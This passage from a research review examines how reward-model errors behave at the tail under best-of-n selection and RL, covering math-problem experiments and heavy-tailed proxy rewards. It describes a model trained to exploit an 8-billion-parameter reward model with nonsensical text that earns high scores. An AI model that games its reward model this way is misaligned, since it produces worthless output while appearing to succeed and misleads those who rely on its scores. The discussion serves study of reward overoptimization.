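The results for the other 59 pairings go in the direction that independence predicts, but they don't show whether the assumption was too pessimistic or too optimistic about the size of the gain. Under independence, correct answers have the same score distribution as incorrect ones, only shifted upward, so comparing the spreads and tails of the two groups would be a more direct test. Best-of-32 also doesn't reach far into the tail. A flaw that affected only the top-scoring thousandth of answers could change the winner's chance of being correct by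 at most about 3 percentage points.

### A failure only at the top

Gui and colleagues used math problems to study the tail further out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it, which gives 16 conditions across the two datasets.

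In three conditions, correctness was still highest at n = 256. In twelve others, it peaked earlier and then fell by at most 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Independent normal error predicts a slow, continuing rise, while independent error with an exponential tail predicts a plateau. The twelve nearly flat curves look more like a plateau, but at this precision it would be hard to tell a plateau from a very slow rise.

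The remaining condition showed a clear failure. With the question included, the reward model Tulu-3 8B did best on MATH-500 at n = 64, and its top 1 percent of answers were correct 5.4 points more often than average. Without the question, it did best at n = 4, and correctness fell by 6.0 points from there to n = 256. Its top 1 percent of answers were then correct 3.1 points less often than average (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 4.8 points), and independent error cannot make the top answers less accurate than average.

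Unlike Starling on programs, Tulu still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in 58 percent of pairs, so mild selection helped and only stricter selection did harm. This pattern resembles the case of the reviewer whose errors are larger on bad plans, although Gui and colleagues did not measure the spread of the errors directly.

The failure without the question may have come from the unfamiliar format, rather than from the lack of a question to judge the answer against. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a fixed placeholder and kept the usual chat format, Tulu's top 1 percent were correct 4.9 points more often than average, almost as good as with the real question. When they removed the question altogether, the answer took the place of the user's message. If that change in format caused the failure, the result is weaker evidence of how reward models behave in normal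 use.

Part of the measured harm may also come from the checker, which looks for a final answer in a box. When Tulu scored answers without the question, its highest-scoring answers were less likely to contain a box. The checker marks a correct solution in the wrong format as incorrect, so even checkable correctness differs slightly from true value.

### Rewards with artificial heavy tails

Ordinary reward models seem to have light tails, so one way to study heavy tails is to create them artificially. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small proxy reward model and used a larger, separately trained reward model as the gold standard. They kept the sign of each proxy score and raised its absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10. With a power of 8, a score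 of 0.5 becomes 0.004, 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561. Training then responds almost entirely to a few extreme scores.

With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved further from its starting point, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With the original scores, no such clear gap appeared between the gold and proxy rewards. The researchers also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in an output's probability more severely than KL divergence. Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so capping it is equivalent to capping chi-squared divergence. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off.

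The experiment does not isolate heavy-tailed error as the cause of the collapse. Raising scores to a power keeps their order, so best-of-n would pick the same answers from the original and transformed scores. The new errors also depend on value. If the original score tracks quality at all, the transformation gives better answers larger positive errors, which usually helps optimization. The collapse must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the proxy's highest-ranked answers were already poor, and the transformation made training concentrate on them. Or a few enormous rewards may have destabilized training, which is closer to the researchers' own explanation.

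In another test, closer to the theorems, they added heavy-tailed random noise to the proxy reward, centred so that each answer's expected reward stayed the same. The appendix on this test lists only Rényi penalties, so it does not show whether a KL penalty would have failed. The noise also differs from the independent error in the theorems, which is fixed for each output. Because the noise leaves each answer's expected reward unchanged, a model gains nothing in the long run by repeating an answer that once scored well by chance.

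Heavy tails can also arise without any transformation, when a model learns to exploit a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They passed the attacker's token IDs directly to the reward model, which has a different vocabulary, and left out the prompt. Attacks of this kind can earn high scores for nonsensical text. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, while the score from a second reward model, which judged the decoded text, rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the second score levelled off instead.

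This supports the first alternative Kwa and colleagues allowed, that a stronger search might find heavier tails than ordinary sampling does. It also bears on the disagreement about what extremely overrated outputs are like. If they are nonsense, they are much worse than average, and independence is an optimistic assumption about them. However, an ordinary language model would almost never write such text, so the result applies more to training that can move far from the original model than to best-of-n. The second reward model is a crude measure of quality, since it scores only the decoded answer and has errors of its own.
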